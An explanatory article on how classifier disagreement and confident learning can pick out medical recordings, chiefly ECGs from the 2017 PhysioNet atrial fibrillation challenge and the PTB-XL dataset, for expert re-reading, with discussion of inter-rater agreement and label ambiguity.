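# Using model disagreement to direct expert review of medical signal labels

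## Labels on medical signals and how they go wrong

A label on a medical recording is the category that a reader or a program has assigned to all or part of it, such as "atrial fibrillation" for a heart tracing or "stage N2" for half a minute of sleep. Hospitals use these labels to treat patients, and researchers use them to train and test software. Some labels are wrong, and qualified readers dispute many more. Re-reading an entire archive takes more expert time than most institutions can spare, so researchers have tried having a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign labels itself, go through the recordings first. Clinicians then re-read only those where its output gives reason to doubt the label. How well this works depends a good deal on where the labels came from and on whether a given recording has a single right answer.

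### The recordings and their labels

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard clinical version has twelve leads, each showing the same heartbeat from a different angle. Clinicians use ECGs to find abnormal rhythms, faults in the heart's electrical conduction, and signs of poor blood supply or of an infarct (an area of dead heart muscle). One ECG can have several labels. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, released 21,837 ten-second ECGs from 18,885 patients, with labels from a list of 71 statements about diagnosis, rhythm and the shape of the waves.

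An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In hospitals, readers look mainly for seizures and for repetitive patterns that may indicate harm to the brain. Labels usually apply to short stretches of the recording. *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023) used ten-second segments and six categories: seizure, four kinds of repetitive pattern, and "other".

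Polysomnography records sleep overnight using an EEG, sensors for eye movements and muscle tone, and usually sensors for breathing and leg movements. Scorers divide the recording into 30-second epochs and assign each epoch one of five stages: W (awake), N1 (the lightest sleep, bordering on waking), N2, N3 (deep sleep) and R (rapid eye movement sleep). An eight-hour recording has 960 epochs. Scorers also mark brief arousals, pauses in breathing and leg movements, but most of the labels relevant here are sleep stages.

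### Two routes to a label

A person can score a recording from scratch or over-read it, meaning that software produces the first interpretation and a clinician checks it. In sleep medicine, a technologist scoring from scratch works through the night epoch by epoch under the rules of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring* (Penzel and Salanitro, 2025) reports that this takes 1.5 to 2 hours per study. Most ECG machines print a first interpretation within moments of the recording, and physicians have over-read these interpretations for decades.

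*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* compared 526 patients' tracings with the machine's readings and found that about 39% of the readings were wrong. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared 159,630 machine reports from a Los Angeles hospital with the versions that physicians signed off between 2011 and 2023. The physicians had altered 31.3% of the reports. They deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the reports that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a change, so the total includes edits that don't affect the diagnosis.

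An unaltered report is harder to interpret, because the physician may have read the tracing carefully and agreed, or may have only glanced at it before signing. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience altered 24.7% of reports, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years, although the most senior group, with more than 36 years, altered only 28.4%. Anchoring, the tendency to stick with a label already on the page, could explain part of the gap between the first two groups. The alteration rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, while the hospital moved to newer versions of the software. Either better software or physicians' growing trust in it could explain the fall.

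Archives often mix both routes, and their records of how each label was made may be incomplete. PTB-XL, for example, contains ECGs recorded from 1989 to 1996. Cardiologists wrote the first report for 67.13% of them, the ECG device wrote it for 31.2%, and 1.67% had no initial report. A second cardiologist then reviewed a large part of the collection and could change the statements directly, but nobody kept a precise list of which ECGs were reviewed or which statements changed.

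Wagner and colleagues therefore had to infer human involvement from whatever traces remained. They marked a record as validated by a human if it met one of three conditions:

- the database names a validating cardiologist (56.9% of records);
- the first report did not come from the device (a further 16.18%);
- the file contains a second opinion (a further 0.62%).

Together these make 73.7%. The other 26.3% have a device-generated report and no surviving sign that a person checked it, though someone may have. Wagner and colleagues consider their estimate very conservative because so much of the collection went through the second check. They also concede that the second cardiologist worked from the first annotation and did not read independently, so even a record with two readers counts as having only one human validation.

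As a partial remedy, they divided the collection into ten parts, filled the last two only with patients whose ECGs all carry the human-validated mark, and recommended the tenth for testing software. Before publication, another cardiologist, a co-author, re-read a random subset of the tenth part and confirmed the labels. In the rest of PTB-XL, a label that a classifier disagrees with may have come from a cardiologist, a second cardiologist's edit of the first one's report, or the software of a 1990s ECG machine. Researchers who later used software to audit the collection's rhythm labels faced the same uncertainty.

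### How far readers agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of recordings to which two readers give the same label. It flatters them, because two people who assigned labels at random would still coincide some of the time. If both scorers call half of all epochs N2, chance alone would make them coincide on N2 in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of epochs, and the other four stages might add another ten points. Cohen's kappa removes this expected share:

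kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If scorers agree 80% of the time and would agree 35% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.69. Their agreement is 69% of the way from chance level (kappa of 0) to perfect (kappa of 1).

Agreement among real sleep scorers is close to this example. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen and colleagues), ten scorers from seven centres each staged the same 50 recordings. Pairs of scorers agreed on 79.1% of epochs, and a version of kappa for more than two readers was 0.71.

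Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. In *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events*, scorers agreed on whether a breathing disturbance was under way in 94% of seconds, but kappa was only 0.32. Most seconds of the night contain no disturbance, so by the formula above, chance alone would produce about 91% agreement.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring*, pooled eleven studies of manual sleep staging and found an overall kappa of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.81). Agreement varied widely between sleep stages.

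| Stage | Pooled kappa |
|---|---|
| W (awake) | 0.70 |
| N1 | 0.24 |
| N2 | 0.57 |
| N3 | 0.57 |
| R (rapid eye movement) | 0.69 |

Every stage has a lower kappa than the overall figure. This could not happen within a single dataset, because the overall kappa is a weighted average of the stage kappas. *Polysomnography in Transition* (Leger, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) takes the overall value from seven studies and the stage values from four. The ranking of the stages is therefore more reliable than the exact differences between them. N1 also ranks last in the Sleep Revolution data, at 0.41.

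N1 is difficult to score because it is a transition. Traces of the brain rhythm typical of relaxed waking persist while the sleeper drifts off, and scorers must decide at which epoch waking has ended. Low agreement is not inevitable, though. Three raters in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reached agreement of 0.93 overall and 0.87 for N1. In the Sleep Revolution project, scorers from the same sleep centre agreed with each other more than with scorers from other centres, which suggests that kappa partly reflects local habit.

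EEG readers do worse. When Jing and colleagues had 30 specialists score 50,697 segments, pairs of specialists agreed on 52% of them, for a kappa of 0.42. How well physicians read ECGs depends on what they are looking for. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians gave the same initial interpretation to 71% of the tracings. They most often missed changes in the ST segment and T wave, the part of the trace that shows the heart recovering between beats.

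### Label errors and ambiguous cases

These disagreements come from either label errors or ambiguous cases. A label error is a label that qualified readers would agree is wrong, such as a typing mistake, a lapse of attention late in a long scoring session, or an infarct that the machine reported in a healthy heart. Re-reading corrects it because competent readers converge on a different label. An ambiguous case is a recording on which qualified readers disagree even after careful reading, so an additional reader only adds another vote. If that vote overwrites the stored label, the archive replaces one defensible label with another and loses the evidence of disagreement. Re-reading can at most document the disagreement, by storing the individual votes or marking the case as disputed.

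Agreement rates alone don't show how much disagreement comes from ambiguous signals and how much from scorers' errors. In *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022) used 95 recordings that panels of 6, 9 or 12 scorers had staged. The whole panel agreed on only 46% of epochs with 6 scorers, 38% with 9 and 32% with 12. They conclude that ambiguity is the rule in sleep staging. Several of them work for Philips, which makes the scoring software under test. Their count of ambiguous epochs must also include some errors, because a single careless scorer out of twelve is enough to break unanimity.

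Other evidence helps a little to distinguish the two. Leger and colleagues describe a Taiwanese programme in which 70 scorers took a test, attended eight half-hour online lectures on the rules, and then scored the same recordings again. Agreement rose from 74.6% to 82.3%. The disagreement that four hours of teaching removed was probably error, or at least misreading of the rules. Jing and colleagues, by contrast, traced most of the variation among EEG readers to decision thresholds. Two experts can perceive the same evidence equally well and still differ because one requires more of it before calling a seizure. Reading more carefully will not resolve that disagreement, but agreeing on a threshold might.

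Scorers who re-review a disputed epoch usually settle on a label, which can make ambiguity look like error. Leger and colleagues also report a study of 45 nights from 15 people with Parkinson's disease. Four scorers staged every epoch, and where fewer than three agreed, two of them reviewed the epoch again and chose a final stage. Agreement rose from 83.1% to 96.6%. Some of that gain must come from corrected mistakes, but the rest may come from compromises that another pair would not have reached.

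The choice of readers can also change the reference standard, the set of labels treated as true when a person or a model is scored (often called the ground truth). In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) had five to seven experts read each of 604 EEGs for status epilepticus, a state of prolonged or near-continuous seizure that needs urgent treatment. They defined the truth as the majority view of three experts and tried every possible trio. The number of patients with the condition ranged from 4 to 18, depending on the trio. Some of the co-authors work for Ceribell, whose detection software the study evaluated, but this range comes only from the human readers' labels.

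### Class probabilities

For each recording, most classifiers compute a probability for every possible label, and these class probabilities sum to 1. An epoch might receive 0.55 for N2, 0.40 for N1 and 0.05 for the other three stages together, and the program would output N2, the label with the highest probability. Bakker and colleagues give a similar example from human scoring, in which the votes of twelve technologists on one stretch of a night were split 0.6 for N3 and 0.4 for N2. A conventional sleep chart would show only N3.

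Suppose an epoch is labelled N3. If the model gives a probability of 0.95 to N2 and almost none to N3, it is reasonable to suspect a label error. If it gives 0.50 to N2 and 0.45 to N3, the epoch is more likely to be ambiguous or of a kind the model has not learned to recognise. The probabilities alone don't show which of these is true. de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, distinguish uncertainty in the recording, which in theory a second opinion cannot reduce, from uncertainty in the model, which a clinician's reading can reduce. They conclude that current methods cannot adequately measure the two separately.

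Class probabilities can also be very inaccurate. De Jong and colleagues warn that standard classifiers may be both overconfident and completely wrong. A model that has learned from faulty labels may also reproduce the faults with high confidence. Under better conditions, the probabilities can be informative. Bakker and colleagues tested software that had learned from nights scored by several experts. Its probabilities correlated with the division of votes among new scorers, at 0.91 over all stages and 0.72 to 0.74 for N1.

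### The workflow in four steps

The general idea also applies outside medical signals. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) ranked images by how likely their labels were to be wrong and how hard they were to label, then sent them for relabelling in that order. In simulations, this corrected labels up to four times as effectively as picking images at random. The procedure for ECGs and sleep recordings has the same four steps, and how useful the result is depends largely on the choices made within each step.

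1. **A model scores the records.** It gives each recording or epoch a label, usually with class probabilities. Several models may do this side by side, in which case their disagreement with one another can stand in for a single model's doubt.
2. **A rule selects some of them.** The rule may pick records whose highest probability is low, records where the model contradicts the stored label, or simply as many as the experts have time for. The selected records are "flagged". A record on which the model and the stored label are wrong in the same way will not stand out, and its error stays in the archive.
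3. **Experts re-read the flagged records.** There may be one expert or a panel. In a blinded review they see neither the earlier label nor the model's output; otherwise anchoring can draw them towards what is already there.
4. **The new readings become a final label.** A single reader's verdict may replace the old label, a panel may vote, or a senior reader may decide where the others differ. The team can also leave a contested record out, or keep the division of votes as its label.

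## The 2017 atrial fibrillation challenge: algorithms' disagreement chose the ECGs to re-read

The organisers of a 2017 atrial fibrillation competition received programs from 75 teams and used disagreement among the ten best to decide which ECGs experts should read again. Most institutions that want to audit their labels have only one model.

PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings, has run the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge every year since 2000. Each challenge sets a problem in signal analysis, and teams present their solutions at the Computing in Cardiology conference. The 2017 problem was to detect atrial fibrillation (AF), the most common lasting disorder of heart rhythm. In AF, the heart's upper chambers, the atria, quiver instead of contracting together. On an ECG, the heartbeats come at irregular intervals, and the P wave, a small bump that normally precedes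 each beat, disappears.

### The recordings and the score

AliveCor, which sells a pocket ECG device, donated 12,186 recordings that owners of the device had made themselves. The user holds one electrode in each hand, which gives a single lead instead of the twelve in a standard hospital ECG. The recordings last 9 to 61 seconds, about 30 on average, and many of the signals are upside down because people held the device the wrong way round. Teams had to label each recording as normal rhythm, AF, other rhythm, or too noisy to classify. The organisers published 8,528 labelled recordings for training, kept the other 3,658 hidden as a test set, and ran the teams' programs on that set themselves.

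The competition's organisers scored the programs with a measure called F1, as they describe in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017). F1 for a label is twice the number of records that have the label in both the program's output and the reference standard, divided by the number that have it in the program's output plus the number that have it in the reference standard. Suppose 286 test records have the reference label AF, and a program reports AF in 300 records, including 250 of those 286. Its F1 for AF is 2 × 250 / (300 + 286) = 0.85. The final score was the average of the F1 values for normal, AF and other.

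### Three versions of the labels

The first version of the labels came with the data. Clifford and colleagues write that AliveCor had obtained them through an outside company and that about 10% had been over-read. The challenge's rules page, PhysioNet's *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (2017), warned entrants that a single expert had classified all the records and that the organisers were re-scoring the ones they trusted least.

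To make the second version of the labels, the organisers looked through all the recordings and moved those too noisy to read by eye into the noisy class, which grew from 46 to 284 records in the training set and from 21 to 133 in the test set. Teams worked with these labels in the official phase, from April to September 2017. The organisers drew on the algorithms only for the third version, which they made for the final scoring.

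Checking 12,186 recordings for noise is much quicker than judging the rhythm in each, and the organisers did not have the time or the people to recheck every label. Their review of 1,129 recordings took 6,074 expert readings, or 5.4 per recording. At that rate, reviewing the whole collection would have taken about 65,000 readings.

### Ranking by disagreement

The organisers reasoned that if many independently written programs give a record the same class as its label, the record is probably easy and the label probably right. Programs should disagree more often on harder records. The organisers therefore assumed that labels reproduced by most of the top programs were correct, and had experts re-read the records on which those programs disagreed.

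They first scored the entries on 710 of the hidden recordings and found that each of the ten best improved the result when combined with the others. They then ranked the whole collection from most to least disagreement among these ten. Clifford and colleagues do not give the formula for this ranking. The experts re-read 1,129 test recordings, 31% of the test set.

Eight experts did the re-reading independently, without knowing the earlier labels. At least three read each recording, and all eight read some. Not all of them were outsiders, since the paper's acknowledgements for annotation include Dave Albert of AliveCor and Roger Mark, one of the organisers. Clifford and colleagues don't explain how they combined conflicting readings into one final label.

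As described, the ranking compares the programs only with one another, not with the stored label. If all ten programs called a record normal and its stored label was "other", the record would fall to the bottom of the list because the programs agreed perfectly. Such a mismatch is among the strongest signs of a label error, and a rule that compared the programs' consensus with the stored label would have caught it.

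### What the re-reading changed

The number of "other" records in the test set fell by a third, while normal and noisy both grew.

| Label | Test records, version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,209 | 2,195 | 2,437 |
| AF | 331 | 315 | 286 |
| Other | 1,097 | 1,015 | 683 |
| Noisy | 21 | 133 | 252 |

Between versions 2 and 3, the normal and noisy classes together gained 361 records, and the AF and "other" classes together lost 361. So at least 361 labels changed, about a third of those the experts reviewed. The true number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions, such as normal to "other" and "other" to normal, cancel out in these totals.

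Clifford and colleagues also break down the 6,074 readings by class of record. These classes appear to be the version 2 labels, since experts gave a different label in most readings of the "other" records. If so, the figures show which classes the programs disagreed on most and how often experts who could not see the old label chose it again.

| Label before re-reading | Records re-read | Share of all test records with that label | Readings that repeated the label |
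|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 386 | 18% | 58% |
| AF | 131 | 42% | 39% |
| Other | 525 | 52% | 24% |
| Noisy | 87 | 65% | 66% |

More than half of the records labeled "other" were among those the programs disagreed on. When experts re-read these records, they chose "normal" in 54% of readings and "other" in 24%. For the AF records they re-read, experts chose AF in 39% of readings and "other" in 28%.

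### How far the experts agreed: Fleiss' kappa

Cohen's kappa compares two readers, but these records had between three and eight, so the organisers used Fleiss' kappa, which works from all possible pairs of readers. *Machine learning for FDA-approved consumer level point of care diagnostics* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides about the competition, illustrates the calculation with real records. Five experts read record B00020, and four called it normal and one "other". Six of the ten pairs of readers agreed, so agreement on this record is 0.60. On record B00011, two of the five said "other" and the remaining three each chose a different label, so only one pair in ten agreed and agreement is 0.10.

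The average of these values over all records is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is calculated from how often the experts used each label. Overall, 49% of readings were normal, 11% AF, 21% "other" and 19% noisy, so two readings picked at random would match with a probability of 0.49² + 0.11² + 0.21² + 0.19² = 0.33. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

Fleiss' kappa for the 1,129 records was 0.245, which implies that two experts reading the same record agreed about 49% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The organisers call this fair agreement. Kappa for each of the four classes was below 0.2, which they call slight agreement.

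A low kappa was to be expected, because the programs were used to select difficult records, and the ranking clearly did find them. It is unknown how much harder these were than the other 2,529 test recordings, because no panel read any of those. Some of the disagreement may also have had little to do with the signals. *Abductive reasoning as the basis to reproduce expert criteria* (Teijeiro, García and colleagues, 2018) reports that the experts who labelled the training and test sets received no instructions beyond the names of the classes.

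The new label is well supported for a record like B00020, where four of five experts agree. B00011 looks more ambiguous. Even if the organisers used the most common answer, only two of the five experts would have chosen its label, and another five could easily have produced a different one. The final reference standard gives each record a single label and doesn't show that the label for B00011 is much less certain.

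### Corrected errors or a changed definition

The organisers describe the three versions as increasingly accurate. This is plausible for many of the records, because several blinded readers are a better basis than one, but the organisers did not measure it. Doing so would have required an independent standard, such as a twelve-lead ECG taken at the same moment. Teijeiro and colleagues recommend labelling from such simultaneous recordings in future.

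The "other" class changed most and was also the vaguest. One expert might reserve it for abnormal rhythms, while another might include slow electrical conduction or an enlarged heart chamber, which can leave the rhythm regular. Of the third of "other" records that were removed from the class, some had probably been mislabeled, but the rest may have been removed only because the second group of readers defined the class more narrowly.

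Teijeiro's team, from the University of Santiago de Compostela, was one of four that tied for first place, and it had relabelled part of the training set twice. *Arrhythmia Classification from the Abductive Interpretation of Short Single-Lead ECG Records* (Teijeiro, García and colleagues, 2017) reports that the training labels were inconsistent and attributes this to a single expert having reviewed them only once. Some records with a long PR interval (a delay in the signal's passage from the upper to the lower chambers) were labelled normal, although this feature generally seemed to lead to the label "other". The team used its classifier's early results to find suspicious records and changed 197 labels, mostly from normal to "other", which raised the share of "other" in the training set from 28.8% to 30.7%.

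Meanwhile, the experts' re-reading of the hidden test set moved labels the opposite way. The organisers updated very few of the training records, usually on one expert's judgement. The two sets had begun with almost identical proportions of each class, but in version 3 "other" made up 28.3% of the training set and only 18.7% of the test set. The organisers were now scoring programs on a different definition of "other" from the one the programs had learned.

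Teijeiro's team inferred from the published class counts that the labelling criteria had probably changed. For a follow-up round it relabelled 747 training records, no longer treating a long PR interval or a wide QRS complex (the large spike of each heartbeat) as enough for "other". The share of "other" in its training set fell to 23.0%, and its score on the hidden test set rose from 0.83 to 0.85. The team had also cut the number of signal features used by one of its classifiers from 79 to 42 and adjusted how its software interprets rhythms, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the relabelling alone. The same people relabelled the same recordings twice within about a year and moved the "other" class in opposite directions because they had changed the definition they were applying.

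The shift also makes the final scores harder to interpret. Clifford and colleagues note in their slides that scores fell by 0.03 on average when they ran the chosen entries on the full test set. They attribute this to overtraining, because teams could submit up to ten official entries and so tune their programs to the part of the test set behind the public leaderboard. But the labels changed from version 2 to version 3 at the same time, and the organisers did not publish scores for the same records under both versions, so some of the fall may come from the new labels.

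### Errors that the algorithms share

The other 2,529 test records, on which the ten programs agreed more, kept their old labels. The organisers' assumption that these labels were right depends on the programs making their mistakes independently. Suppose three programs each mislabel 10% of records and there are only two possible labels. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on only 2.8% of records. If all three mislabel the same records, the majority is wrong on 10%, and disagreement flags none of them.

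The Challenge programs fell somewhere in between. Separate teams had written them using a variety of methods, but all the programs had learned from the same 8,528 training records, including the same faulty labels. For example, Teijeiro's team found training records labeled AF that showed atrial flutter, a related disorder in which the atria beat very fast but regularly. Programs that learn from such records may all call flutter AF, and their agreement would then make the wrong labels on flutter recordings look uncontroversial.

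Later work on the same programs shows that this risk is real. In *Atrial fibrillation detection in outpatient electrocardiogram monitoring* (Bahrami Rad, Galloway and colleagues, 2021), researchers from Emory University and AliveCor combined six Challenge programs with AliveCor's own and tested the combination on 4,644 new recordings. It raised 105 false alarms for AF, and nearly half of them were atrial flutter. The researchers point out that flutter is sometimes hard to tell from AF in the single lead the device records. If so, part of the error comes from the signal, and adding more programs that read the same lead will not remove it.

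A random audit sample that included unflagged records would have given an estimate of the remaining errors. Having the experts read 200 unflagged records as many times, on average, as the flagged ones would have added about 1,080 readings, or 18% more work.

*Large Language Models Powered Multiagent Ensemble for Mitigating Hallucination* (2024), a more recent paper, does report figures of this kind. Seven language models read written ECG reports, not the tracings, and voted on whether each mentioned AF or flutter. Cases without enough agreement went to a person. In a test on 600 randomly chosen cases, a threshold of four votes out of seven sent only one case to human review and gave 98.2% accuracy, so about eleven cases were wrong and nearly all of them had skipped review. A stricter threshold raised accuracy to 99% but sent 80 cases to human review and still left about five or six errors.

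### The case for voting

The organisers also used the entries to argue that many programs together are better than the best one. Teijeiro's team had the highest single score, 0.831, which tied with three others at 0.83 after rounding. Clifford and colleagues then combined the programs' labels by vote, taking the most common label as the answer.

| Method | Score (average F1) |
|---|---|
| Best single entry | 0.831 |
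| Vote of the top 10 | 0.844 |
| Vote of the top 30 | 0.847 |
| Vote of the top 50 | 0.851 |
| Vote of all 75 | 0.855 |
| Weighted vote of 45 | 0.858 |
| Weighted vote of 45, with signal quality | 0.868 |

The score kept rising as weaker programs joined the vote, which suggests that they were right on some records where the leaders failed. For the weighted votes, the organisers used LASSO, a statistical method that gives each program a weight and sets the weights of the least useful ones to zero. It kept 45 of the 75 programs. The best vote also used measures of how clean each recording was. It beat the top single entry by 0.037, which Clifford and colleagues describe as a 4% boost.

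These scores use the version 3 labels, and the ten best programs determined which of those labels the experts reviewed. That biases any ranking made this way, so tests on other recordings are more persuasive. An annotation service labeled the 4,644 recordings in the 2021 study, and a cardiologist then reviewed and corrected the labels. On these recordings, the combination of seven programs reached an F1 of 0.900 for AF, compared with 0.885 for AliveCor's program and 0.874 for the best Challenge entry. Without AliveCor's program, the other six together reached 0.895. *A Crowdsourced AI Framework for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Bahrami Rad, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) combined six open-source Challenge programs and tested them on two AliveCor collections and one from the Apple Watch. On average, the combination outperformed each of its members, and its performance varied less from one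 collection to another. It missed more AF than AliveCor's own program but raised fewer false alarms.

Voting among these programs thus modestly improves AF detection, and the improvement carries over to new recordings. This supports using a panel of programs to read ECGs. It gives less support for treating their agreement as proof that a label is right, because the 2021 combination still got flutter wrong.

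### Errors that later users found

The organisers conceded that agreement remained low after the re-reading and that the training labels could be improved. Later researchers worked mainly with the training set, because the test set, where the experts had done their re-reading, stayed private. Version 3 of the training labels, which PhysioNet released in November 2017, is almost the same as version 2 and includes very little of the panel's work.

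*Supervised SVM Transfer Learning for Modality-Specific Artefact Detection in ECG* (Moeyersons, Morales and colleagues, 2021) used a relabelling of the 5,334 training records that the Challenge had labelled normal or noisy. Four annotators marked a record as clean if they could confidently pick out the main spike of every heartbeat, and as contaminated otherwise. All four agreed on 3,857 records, and 37.7% of these, about 1,450, were contaminated. The Challenge had labelled only 284 of the 5,334 as noisy. Most of this gap need not be error, because the standards differ and a reader may recognise a normal rhythm even when part of the trace is unreadable. But a program that learns from the Challenge's "normal" class will learn from many poor recordings.

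De Guio, Rienstra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms*, found mistakes in the AF labels. They tested AF-detection software from Idoven, a Madrid company where several of them work, on all 8,528 training records with the version 3 labels. Cardiologists then checked the cases where the software and the label disagreed, and the team scored the software again on the corrected labels. The share of its AF alarms that were right rose from 75.2% to 78.0%, and overall accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.4%. These percentages imply that the cardiologists sided with the software in roughly 27 of about 335 disagreements and with the existing label in the rest. Apart from a few illustrative examples, they did not check records where the software and the label agreed, so the count leaves out any mistakes the two shared.

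## Stored ECG labels checked against software

The organisers of the 2017 Challenge ranked ECGs by how much ten programs disagreed with one another, without using the stored labels. An auditor with a single model can compare the model's output with the stored label. Two teams have done this with large collections of twelve-lead ECGs. Researchers in Belfast used a neural network to search PTB-XL for wrong rhythm labels, and people then read the most suspicious ECGs. Researchers in Brazil compared cardiologists' reports on more than two million ECGs with the output of an established ECG program. Fixed rules resolved most of the conflicts, and people read the 34,512 ECGs with unresolved conflicts.

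### A network trained on a different archive

In *Automated Identification of Label Errors in Large Electrocardiogram Datasets*, Doggart, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) looked for wrong rhythm labels in PTB-XL, where some labels come straight from a 1990s ECG machine. Three of the five authors worked for PulseAI, a Belfast company with a private archive of labelled ECGs from more than a million patients in seven countries. The team trained a neural network on three quarters of a set of 368,202 ECGs from this archive to distinguish seven rhythms: sinus rhythm (the heart's normal rhythm), atrial fibrillation, atrial flutter, the rhythm of an implanted pacemaker, and three rarer ones in which the heartbeat starts in an unusual place.

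Sinus rhythm accounted for 92% of the training ECGs, while ventricular rhythm, the rarest, had only 149 examples. A network can score well on such data by labeling almost every ECG as sinus rhythm. The team therefore discarded some of the sinus ECGs and repeated those of other rhythms until each rhythm had 149,000 examples, using each flutter ECG about 59 times.

The network was not trained on PTB-XL, so it could not have memorised mistakes in the labels it was auditing. Auditors with only one collection usually use cross-validation to avoid this problem, for example by dividing the records into four parts and scoring each with a model trained on the other three. Training on a separate archive is a stronger safeguard because the network cannot learn habits peculiar to PTB-XL's readers. It could still make some of the same errors, because its own training labels came from physicians who reviewed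 a machine's interpretation. Doggart and colleagues suspect that this routine lets many errors into ECG archives.

### Confident learning, step by step

The team passed the network's class probabilities and PTB-XL's rhythm labels to cleanlab, an open-source program that implements confident learning. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the method, which works with any classifier that produces class probabilities.

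It begins by calculating a threshold for each label. For flutter, it takes all the records with the stored label "flutter", looks up the probability that the model gave to flutter on each, and averages these numbers. With three such records at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, the threshold would be 0.60. In general:

threshold for a label = sum of the model's probabilities for that label, over the records that carry it / number of records that carry it

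A record's self-confidence is the probability that a model gives to the record's stored label, so each threshold is the average self-confidence of the records in one class.

Next, the method looks for each record's probable true class. A class qualifies if the model's probability for it is at least the threshold for that class. If several classes qualify, the method takes the one with the highest probability. If none does, the method leaves the record out of the count.

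Suppose a record has the stored label "atrial fibrillation", and the model assigns probabilities of 0.25 to fibrillation, 0.70 to flutter and 0.05 to sinus rhythm. The thresholds are 0.80 for fibrillation and 0.60 for flutter. Flutter exceeds its threshold and fibrillation doesn't, so the probable true class is flutter. The method flags the record because this conflicts with the label.

If the two rhythms are swapped, the stored label is flutter and the model gives 0.70 to fibrillation and 0.25 to flutter. A rule based on the highest probability would flag this record too. Confident learning does not, because 0.70 is below the fibrillation threshold of 0.80. The model usually gives a higher probability than that to records labelled fibrillation, so 0.70 is weak evidence from this model. The thresholds correct for a model whose probabilities tend to be too high for some classes and too low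 for others. This helps here because training on equal numbers of every rhythm tends to inflate the probabilities of the rare ones.

The method then counts the records in a table with a row for each stored label and a column for each probable true class. The first example adds one to the cell for "labelled fibrillation, probably flutter". Records off the table's diagonal, whose label and probable class differ, are suspected label errors. Because some records have no probable class, the method scales each row up to the number of records that carry the label. If 1,000 records are labelled fibrillation, of which 760 are probably fibrillation, 40 are probably flutter and the rest have no probable class, the method estimates that 1,000 × 40 / 800 = 50 are mislabelled flutters.

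Doggart and colleagues ranked the flagged ECGs for review by self-confidence, lowest first, so the example at 0.25 would come after a record at 0.02. Northcutt and colleagues also describe ranking by margin, which is the probability of the stored label minus the highest probability among the other labels. In the example, the margin is 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that no error in the model's probabilities is large enough to push a probability across its threshold. The method also assumes that each record has one true label and that the chance of a mistake depends only on that label. ECG rhythms fit these assumptions loosely. A PTB-XL record can have several rhythm labels or none, and readers are more likely to mistake flutter for fibrillation when the heartbeat is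 irregular.

### What the reviewers found

Confident learning flagged 515 of the 21,837 ECGs, or 2.36%. Two experienced ECG interpreters reviewed the top 200 and could see both the stored label and the model's suggestion. They agreed on 190, and an outside cardiologist decided the other ten.

| Stored rhythm label | Model's label right | Model's label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 34 | 42 |
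| Wrong | 118 | 4 | 122 |
| Missing | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

Of the 200 ECGs, 158 (79%) had a wrong rhythm label or none. Of the 164 that had a rhythm label, 122 (74%) had a wrong one. In eight ECGs, a stored label and the model's label were both right, because these ECGs had more than one stored rhythm label and only one of those labels was wrong.

Doggart and colleagues suggest that applying the model's labels without review would still improve the collection. Among the top 200 flagged ECGs, this would have raised the number of correct labels from 42 to 156, but also replaced 34 correct labels with wrong ones. The balance of corrections to new errors would probably be worse among the other 315 flagged ECGs, where the model's evidence against the stored label was weaker.

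Most of the corrections involved atrial fibrillation and flutter. Across the 200 ECGs, the review reduced atrial fibrillation labels from 124 to 40 and increased flutter labels from 2 to 90. Pacemaker labels fell from 18 to 5, and sinus rhythm hardly changed, from 56 to 59. The review also produced two labels of junctional rhythm, in which the heartbeat starts between the upper and lower chambers, and four labels of fast rhythms that the network had not learned to recognise.

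The 88 additional flutters would more than double PTB-XL's flutter class. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate ECG models, lists only 73 flutter labels in the entire collection, compared with 1,514 for fibrillation. A program trained on PTB-XL therefore learns from data in which fewer than half of the known flutters are labelled correctly, and most of the rest appear to be labelled fibrillation. The fibrillation class would lose only about 6% of its labels, so the errors may barely matter to researchers who study fibrillation alone.

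Reviewers who see a suggestion may lean towards it, but there are signs that most of these were label errors rather than ambiguous cases. The two interpreters reached a consensus on 95% of the ECGs. Doggart and colleagues print five of the tracings and argue that anyone with ECG training could classify them. One shows clear flutter waves under the label "atrial fibrillation", and another has a pacemaker label but no sign of a pacemaker. However, they chose these examples themselves, and the two interpreters did not record independent readings, so it is unclear how often they agreed before discussion.

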